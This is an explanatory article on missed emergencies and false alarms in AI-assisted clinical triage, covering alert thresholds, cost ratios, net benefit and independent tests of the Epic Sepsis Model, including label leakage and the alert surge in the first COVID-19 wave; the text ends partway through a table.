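# Missed Emergencies and False Alarms in AI-Assisted Clinical Triage

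## Triage, its two kinds of error and what each costs

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It is necessary because there are rarely enough ambulances, beds and doctors to attend to everyone at once. Call-takers, paramedics and nurses have triaged patients for decades using written protocols and their own judgement. Hospitals and ambulance services now also use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the job, and people at home ask chatbots whether their symptoms warrant a trip to hospital.

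Early-warning models are a related kind of software for patients already admitted to hospital. They repeatedly score each patient's risk of getting worse and alert staff when a score rises above a set level, called the alert threshold. A nurse can calculate the simplest scores on paper from pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Newer models apply machine learning to the electronic patient record.

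### From the emergency call to the ward

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has a fever and has become confused. Her son types her symptoms into a chatbot, which recommends a doctor's appointment. He doubts the advice and calls the emergency number, where a call-taker asks scripted questions and sets a priority for the ambulance. Some services also use software that analyses the call live and prompts the call-taker. At the emergency department, a triage nurse takes her temperature, pulse and blood pressure and assigns her an urgency level, which largely determines how long she waits. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A doctor finds a urinary infection and admits her. On the ward, an early-warning model recalculates her risk as new measurements and laboratory results enter her record. If the infection turns into sepsis, a life-threatening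 condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs, her risk score should cross the alert threshold, so that a nurse sees her before the next routine round.

Each of these steps can go wrong in two directions. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard, which is the definition or expert judgement of the right answer. Overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent than that standard. For a model that either alerts or does not, undertriage is a miss and overtriage is a false alarm.

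Undertriage can delay care for serious conditions, while overtriage sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily, which adds to crowding and draws staff away from other patients, according to *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge urgency. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) cite research on septic shock, the gravest form of sepsis, that associated each hour of delay with a 3.6 to 9.9% increase in mortality.

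The reference standard can be unreliable. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) scored models against the triage levels that nurses had assigned, and acknowledges that nurses vary in how they assign them. "Undertriage" in such a study means the software rated a patient less urgent than a nurse did, and the nurse may have been wrong. Other studies measure undertriage by what later happened to the patient.

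### One table, several measures

Suppose a hospital runs an early-warning model on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 are seriously ill. The numbers are invented. With the alert threshold at a level called Setting A, the results look like this:

| Setting A | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 (true positives) | 970 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,150 |
| No alert | 120 (false negatives, or misses) | 8,730 (true negatives) | 8,850 |
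| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 8,730 of 9,700, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 180 of 1,150, or about 16%. Its reciprocal, the number needed to evaluate, is how many alerts staff must check on average to find one true case, here a little over six.

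People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, partly because the two share a numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, separate them by what the user knows at the time. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients who turned out to be ill that the model had flagged, while positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who turn out to be ill. A nurse who has just been paged knows only that the model flagged the patient, so positive predictive value is the measure that applies to her.

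The choice of denominator can also make a bad result look good. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* divides undertriaged cases by all cases. Setting A has an undertriage rate of only 1.2% (120 of 10,000) by that formula, although the model misses 40% of seriously ill patients.

Now suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold to Setting B. The model catches more of the ill patients but also flags many more of the others.

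| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Missed patients | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 970 | 2,425 |
| All alerts | 1,150 | 2,665 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 9% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 6.4 | 11.1 |

Each threshold produces its own table of this kind. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of well patients flagged, across all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that the model scores a random ill patient above a random well one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Straight lines through Settings A and B enclose an area of about 0.81. Because the AUROC summarizes the model across all thresholds, a hospital can't use it to choose between 1,150 alerts and 2,665.

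AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the AUROC would not change if every risk estimate were divided by 100, even though the sickest patient on the ward would then appear to be in almost no danger.

### Why most alerts are false

The great majority of alerts are wrong under either setting, mainly because serious illness is rare in this group. Setting A wrongly flags 10% of the 9,700 well patients, or 970 people, more than three times the 300 who are ill. Even if it caught all 300, fewer than a quarter of its alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct at 60% sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 98%.

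The general relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, even if a score had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than any in use, a third of its alerts would be false alarms. If its specificity were 96%, two thirds would be.

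In one story, an 18-year-old student gave blood and learned by letter that her HIV screening test was repeatedly reactive. The test had nearly 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but only about two in 10,000 students like her had the virus, so the chance that she was infected was around 4%.

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Romero-Brufau and colleagues observe that a diagnostic test wrong half the time would normally be unacceptable, whereas an early-warning score wrong half the time requires only two brief bedside checks for each deteriorating patient found. They object to choosing between scores by AUROC. In their example, a score with an AUROC of 0.93 reaches 85% sensitivity with 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them true. A ward with few nurses might well prefer a second score with an AUROC of 0.88, which reaches 70% sensitivity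 with six alerts a day, about one in three of them true.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the charge that AUROC is misleading when a condition is rare. They argue that it measures ranking and shouldn't be expected to reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Their disagreement with AUROC's critics is limited, since they also hold that no AUROC, however high, is enough to show that a model is useful.

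### From costs to an alert threshold

Where, then, should a hospital set the threshold? Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, in any unit that suits both, and let p be a patient's risk of being seriously ill. If the model stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN, because silence does harm only when the patient is ill. If the model alerts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Alerting is cheaper when

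(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging gives the rule: alert when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is as bad as 99, the threshold is 1%. The idea goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derived thresholds for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, order a test first or do neither.

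In the invented hospital, moving from Setting A to Setting B finds 60 more ill patients and adds 1,455 false alarms, or about 24 false alarms for each extra ill patient found. Setting B is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula gives the same answer. Lowering the threshold flags 1,515 extra patients, of whom 60, or 4%, are ill, and 4% is the right threshold when a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

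By the same calculation, the model is worth using only if a miss is between about 5 and about 121 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the hospital should switch the model off, and above it staff should skip the model and check everybody.

If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert, 24 false alarms take four hours of work, which many people would think reasonable for finding one seriously ill patient sooner. For all 60 patients, the false alarms take about 240 hours.

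Choosing an alert setting implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the hospital never discusses it. Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, treats the two errors as equally bad. Setting A is 89% accurate and Setting B is 75% accurate, but a model that never alerts would be 97% accurate. Another common statistic, the Youden index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is higher for Setting B (0.55) than for Setting A (0.50) because, with 3% of patients ill, it gives one miss the same weight as about 32 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reject the Youden index for setting thresholds because, they argue, sensitivity and specificity almost never matter equally in medicine.

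The simple formula assigns no harm to correct decisions, but some patients die even when the alert comes in time. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply a fuller version to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors catch and 5% of those who have needless surgery. Catching a cancer lowers the risk by 80 percentage points, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. In triage, likewise, C_FN should be the extra harm of missing a patient compared with catching her. Where treatment can do little, this extra harm may be much less than the total harm of the illness.

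### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a way of comparing models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their starting point was that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% risk is in effect accepting nine needless treatments for each useful one. Given such a threshold t, the net benefit of a model is

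net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of patients. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the exchange rate between false alarms and true ones, so that at a threshold of 10% each false alarm cancels one ninth of a true positive.

At that exchange rate, Setting A scores 180 − 970/9, or about 72 net true positives per 10,000 patients. Setting B scores 240 − 2,425/9, or about −29, so the hospital would do better with no model. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of 2%, Setting B scores higher, at about 190 to Setting A's 160, while checking every patient scores 102. A decision curve plots these scores over a range of thresholds, alongside those for treating everyone and treating no one, which require no model. A model is worth using only at thresholds where it scores higher than both.

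*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses a known algebraic link between net benefit and positive predictive value to make decision curves easier to read. Net benefit is above zero exactly when positive predictive value exceeds the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is therefore positive in Setting A, where positive predictive value is 16%, and negative in Setting B, where it is 9%.

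All of this depends on calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. A 4% threshold makes sense only if about four in 100 patients with that score are ill. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, they found 23% more cancers than the model's estimates implied, even though its AUROC was 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues, who report the result, warn that poor calibration near the threshold can make a model's net benefit lower than that of using no model. ADNEX still had an advantage over using no model at every threshold they considered reasonable.

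### Writing unequal costs into a score

In 2019, an international competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive care and scored their models by the consequences of their errors. The organisers, Reyna and colleagues, assembled more than 60,000 patient records from three American hospital systems. Each model had to predict, for every hour of every patient's stay, whether sepsis was coming. Standard measures ignore how early an alarm arrives, so the organisers wrote a utility function, a rule that awards or deducts points for each hourly prediction.

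PhysioNet (2019) published the point values for right and wrong predictions of sepsis. For a patient who develops sepsis, a positive prediction earns points from 12 hours before onset until three hours after, with a maximum of 1.0 at six hours before. A negative prediction for that patient loses more points as onset approaches and passes, up to 2.0. A positive prediction loses 0.05 points if it comes more than 12 hours before onset or if the patient never develops sepsis. The organisers rescaled the totals so that a model that never predicts sepsis scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

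Reyna and colleagues did not derive these values from measured harm. They describe them as reflecting "broad clinical realities" and invite hospitals to substitute their own. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, calculated that the prediction at the hour of onset carries about 33 times the weight of one made 12 hours earlier. The earlier prediction has 0.05 at stake, the same as a false alarm, so the prediction at onset also outweighs a false alarm by about 33 to 1. Under the cost formula, that ratio means alerting at a risk of about 3%.

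Hammoud and colleagues' own model, which came sixth, shows how such a score can go wrong. At the threshold that maximised utility on their held-out test data, it flagged 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis at least once during their stay. Among the septic patients it detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, well before the window in which alarms are rewarded. The team attributes this to the weights, which count time points near onset so heavily that a model can benefit from raising a patient's risk score over many earlier hours for a small gain at the end. This is only one team's model, but every team was competing on the same utility function.

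Part of the problem is that the competition deducted 0.05 points for each hour a patient was wrongly flagged, so a 20-hour false alarm lost 1.0 point, even though most of the interruption on a ward comes when staff are first paged.

The competition also showed that a model's utility score in one hospital system may not predict its score in another. Teams had training data from two of the hospital systems and none from the third. The teams' ranking by AUROC hardly changed between the first system and the third (a correlation of 0.94), so models could still put patients in roughly the right order at an unfamiliar hospital. But the teams' rankings by utility in those two systems were unrelated (−0.03). External validation, which tests a model on patients from places or times not used to build it, therefore has to cover the alerts as well as the ranking of patients.

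### What a single cost ratio leaves out

The formula requires a cost ratio, which no dataset contains. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries what cancer risk would justify the more extensive operation for an ovarian tumour, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%, according to Van Calster and colleagues. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 needless operations for each cancer treated properly, while one who chooses 40% accepts 1.5. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' valuations also tend to differ from patients', and think patients' views should count for more. In triage, the people who disagree also bear different burdens. Patients suffer the harm from a miss, while nurses answer false alarms on top of their other work and managers have to find the beds.

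Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, conclude that there is no universally correct ratio for weighing missed emergencies against false alarms, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones. They also found that language models have built-in ratios. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation, then estimated the ratio that best explained both answers. Across 1,248 case variants, the implied weight on missed emergencies ranged from moderate to strong, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

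Stating the desired ratio in the prompt helps with some models. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratio closely, Claude Fable 5 shifted in the right direction but by less than asked, and some models run without reasoning hardly changed. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) got worse results from four older, freely downloadable models on a diabetes dataset. They tried three wordings on each model, and the output shifted correctly as the stated cost of either error rose in only two of the 12 combinations. A hospital that writes its priorities into a prompt still has to test whether the software's output reflects them.

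The formula uses a single value of C_FN for every miss, but the harm depends partly on how long the miss lasts. A ward model that fails to flag a patient at noon may flag her at one o'clock, and a nurse may notice her in between. An hour's delay is serious in septic shock but usually not in a simple urinary infection. The size of the error also matters, since placing a level 1 patient in level 2 is a smaller error than placing her in level 4. A single count of misses does not distinguish between any of these cases.

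C_FP also varies. One more false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time on a quiet shift, but on a busy one it takes her away from someone who is ill. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about waiting lists, where each needless referral delays a patient who needs the appointment. False alarms also change how staff treat the next alert. Receiving too many alerts, mostly false, makes staff pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report from experience that there is a "sweet spot" in the daily number of alerts, since too many wear staff out and with too few they forget the routine for responding.

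Alert fatigue can cause a more sensitive setting to help fewer patients than a less sensitive one. Setting A flags 180 ill patients and Setting B flags 240, but a flag helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose staff respond properly to 90% of true alerts under Setting A but only 60% under Setting B, where they have more than twice as many alerts to answer. Then 162 patients get help under Setting A and 144 under Setting B.

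## The Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient records, released an early-warning model for sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent test. The model did much worse in the test than Epic had reported. Epic released a revised version in 2022, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, the version tested at Michigan.

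### Why hospitals want an early warning

Doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis. Its common signs, including fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count, can resemble other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's article *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor at Michigan, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that it can be very hard to tell which patients who arrive with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States.

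Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better against sepsis when given early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that associated each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Timing seems to matter much less for patients who only might have sepsis. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* covers 34,087 patients, about 40% of whom had only possible sepsis. Very few of that group developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made minimal difference to their outcomes. An early warning is therefore most valuable when a patient is developing sepsis and nobody has yet recognised it.

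### A model that came with the records

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Epic developed it using records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model has 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders, according to the company's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, though the use of medication orders later proved to be a problem.

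Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

The model spread quickly because many hospitals already had the software it runs in. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's patient records, and 170 of Epic's customers, which together had hundreds of hospitals, used the sepsis model. The Michigan researchers attributed its spread to easy integration and loose federal regulation. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that hospitals also wanted such a tool because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

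### The 2021 test

Karandeep Singh, a doctor at Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw the health system's use of machine learning. The health system had a licence for Epic's model. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but no outsider had checked this claim. Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues then tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They compared the model's scores from before sepsis began with what later happened to each patient. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalisations, or about 7%.

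The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic's own documents, and results it had reported jointly with some health systems, gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare).

At Michigan's threshold of 6, the published counts work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
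|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was thus 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18% of the septic patients, so the model did better than chance. But it missed two thirds of the septic patients, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

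That figure of eight assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert and that sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a success. Healthcare Innovation reported that a nurse who rechecked patients every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

### What the 7% measures

Many readers of the news coverage will have come away with a different number. Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model caught just 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had overlooked. That is wrong because the researchers did not gather all the patients whom clinicians had missed and count how many the model flagged. The mistake is understandable because the paper described the result in much the same way, in a sentence that Fierce Healthcare quoted.

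In 183 hospitalisations with sepsis, the model raised an alert and the patient did not receive antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. These are the cases in which the model might have helped. The 7% is their share of all 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, including those in which doctors acted promptly.

The share of late-treated patients whom the model flagged can be worked out from another figure. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% still received timely antibiotics. That gives approximately this breakdown:

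| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,685 | 867 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 183 (21%) of the about 867 patients who did not get timely antibiotics. This is three times the misquoted figure, but still poor. Late antibiotics are also only a rough sign that a clinician missed sepsis, since the drugs can arrive late even when a doctor recognises it at once.

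The researchers compared the model unfavourably with ordinary practice. The same table shows that about 66% of septic patients received antibiotics in time, while the model flagged only 33%.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold, saying that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one would suit the doctors and nurses looking after the patient. It also said the researchers had left out the tuning that should come before real use.

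Michigan's choice of threshold doesn't account for the model's poor performance. The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher one would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, but it could not have found any of the 1,709 patients the model missed, and it would probably have missed more. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. EHRIntelligence reported on a further study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but led to too many misses and later detection. Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's weights as static, so hospitals seem to have had little to adjust apart from the threshold.

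Epic's better argument was that the model, used in real time, would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed. The model raised 6,971 alerts at Michigan, or about 38 for each of these patients. If checking each alert takes ten minutes, that is a little over six hours of work per patient, and a hospital could reasonably decide that treating one septic patient sooner is worth that time. But this assumes that the alerts for all 183 patients came early enough to make a difference and that staff kept responding after dozens of false ones.

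The company also said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Such evidence needs careful interpretation. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study of the model that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Its researchers identified sepsis patients by billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have brought milder cases into the later group, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

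The Michigan researchers complained that the documents on the model's performance were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Epic answered that its customers could look up the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. Both statements can be true, but researchers without access to a customer's system could not check the model.

### Who has sepsis, and since when?

Much of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 may come from the reference standard. Sepsis has no single diagnostic test, so anyone who trains or checks a model has to choose a rule for deciding which patients had it and when it began.

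Epic identified sepsis cases from hospitals' billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected to both choices. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes don't reliably identify who had sepsis. A model trained on the time of intervention learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians are known to miss some cases.

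The Michigan researchers instead accepted either of two sets of criteria for sepsis. One was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The other required both a diagnosis code for sepsis and measurements in the patient's record showing two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of a failing organ, all within six hours.

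In the University of Michigan account, Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides differ over the definition and timing of sepsis. He questions whether Epic's definition means much to a hospital or a patient.

The definition of sepsis can affect how well a model appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues compare the AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan with 0.83 for the same model in a study that used diagnosis codes, but the two studies took place in different hospitals, which could account for part of the difference. Their own comparison, which used the revised model, avoids this problem by applying three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and the number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

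Clinical criteria also depend on doctors' judgement. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Records don't show suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for a blood culture and antibiotics placed close together, as in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance of deep-learning-based sepsis risk assessment*. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any septic patient who never received treatment. The CDC definition, which Michigan used in 2021, also relies on cultures and antibiotics. The 1,709 misses may therefore not include patients whom both the doctors and the model overlooked.

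Even accurate sepsis predictions may come later than clinicians want them. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions drawn from eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that perfectly predicted the formal onset four hours ahead would still alert clinicians three hours after the average time they chose.

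The survey covered only eight cases, and people may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward. Even so, the result suggests that an alert before the formal onset of sepsis is not always early.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with a urinary infection, already on the ward, looks worse at two o'clock. A doctor suspects sepsis, sends blood for culture and orders antibiotics. The antibiotic order goes into her electronic record, and the model uses it as an input. At twenty past two the model recalculates her risk, and her score crosses the threshold. At three o'clock a laboratory result shows that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

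A researcher who reviews the patient's record sees an alert 40 minutes before onset and counts it as a successful prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer has slipped into the inputs. The order predicts sepsis very well because a trained person has already examined the patient and reached a conclusion.

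Kamran and colleagues set out to measure how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from alerts like this one. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe sepsis, as signs that a clinician had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Among patients with an antibiotic order, the median order came 55 minutes before they met the criteria, and a quarter came more than 11 hours before. American quality rules encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early, which may partly explain the timing of these orders.

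The team then took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time before discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 overstates the model's ability to predict sepsis because it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 of the 2021 test, which also excluded scores from after onset. When the researchers also excluded scores from after a clinician had begun to act, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

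About 5% of the alerts issued before sepsis was recognised were correct (the positive predictive value), and about 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis. Picking patients at random would have found septic ones at about the same rate.

Blood culture orders mattered most. The AUROC was 0.53 with the cut-off at the blood culture order alone, and 0.61, barely below the starting figure, with the cut-off at the order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues think this is because doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

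Besides leakage, performance may have fallen because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders in their records at the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To check this, the team grouped septic patients by how much data the model had. Performance fell in every group, but by less where there was more data. The team also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

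A model without access to the orders lost 0.09, while Epic's lost 0.15. Roughly, more than half of the Epic model's loss appears to have come from having to predict earlier with less data, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians were doing. The split is approximate because nurses' scores may also partly reflect suspicion of sepsis. The comparison still suggests that removing antibiotic orders from the inputs would not have produced a good early warning.

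An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four to appear in 47.1% of hospitalisations, and a doctor may order it without suspecting sepsis. Some alerts that the analysis discarded could therefore have given clinicians new information.

### What a correct alert is worth

A standard table of results counts every flagged septic patient equally, regardless of when the alert came. At Michigan, the model flagged 79% of septic patients at some point in their stay, but only 20% before a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Roughly three quarters of its correct alerts therefore came after such an order. These late alerts raise the model's measured sensitivity, but their benefit in the cost formula is close to zero, and each takes a doctor as long to answer as any other alert.

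A late alert may still speed up care. A doctor can order a test and then get called away, or a nurse may not know what the doctor suspects. In a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the model's warnings. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics. The model's accuracy before clinicians recognize sepsis shows how much new information its alerts contain, but not what happens once staff respond to them.

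### Why accuracy differed between hospitals

Michigan's main hospital is a large academic centre that treats many very sick people, so its results may not hold elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests. However, those tests differed in their definitions and cut-offs as well as their hospitals. The 0.47 is Kamran and colleagues' figure for predictions made before sepsis was recognised, while the higher results came from easier tasks.

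Wong and colleagues later tested the first version of the model in four American health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition and the same method of analysis in each. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between the hospitals or their patients must explain much of that range.

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined why the model's performance varied between hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several conditions at once and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in people who are already very ill. For example, a fast heart rate is a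 much weaker sign of sepsis in someone having chemotherapy, who may have several other reasons for it, than in a patient recovering from a minor operation. The study can't show which of these hospital characteristics matters most, because it covered only nine hospitals and the characteristics are likely to occur together.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. Those hospitals may also have less sepsis, which lowers the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, even where the model is better at ranking patients by risk. For example, at the sensitivity and specificity measured in Michigan in 2021, that share would fall from 12% to about 4% in a hospital where only 2% of patients developed sepsis.

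## Sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

A model's performance can also change within a single hospital, sometimes in a few weeks. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The pause stopped correct alerts as well as false ones. Before the pandemic, the model had flagged a third of septic patients before onset.

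Karandeep Singh, whose committee oversaw the model, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts felt "untenable" to the nurses. The nurses' reports prompted Singh and colleagues to find out whether other hospitals had seen the same thing.

### More alerts from fewer patients

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores from four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

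| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

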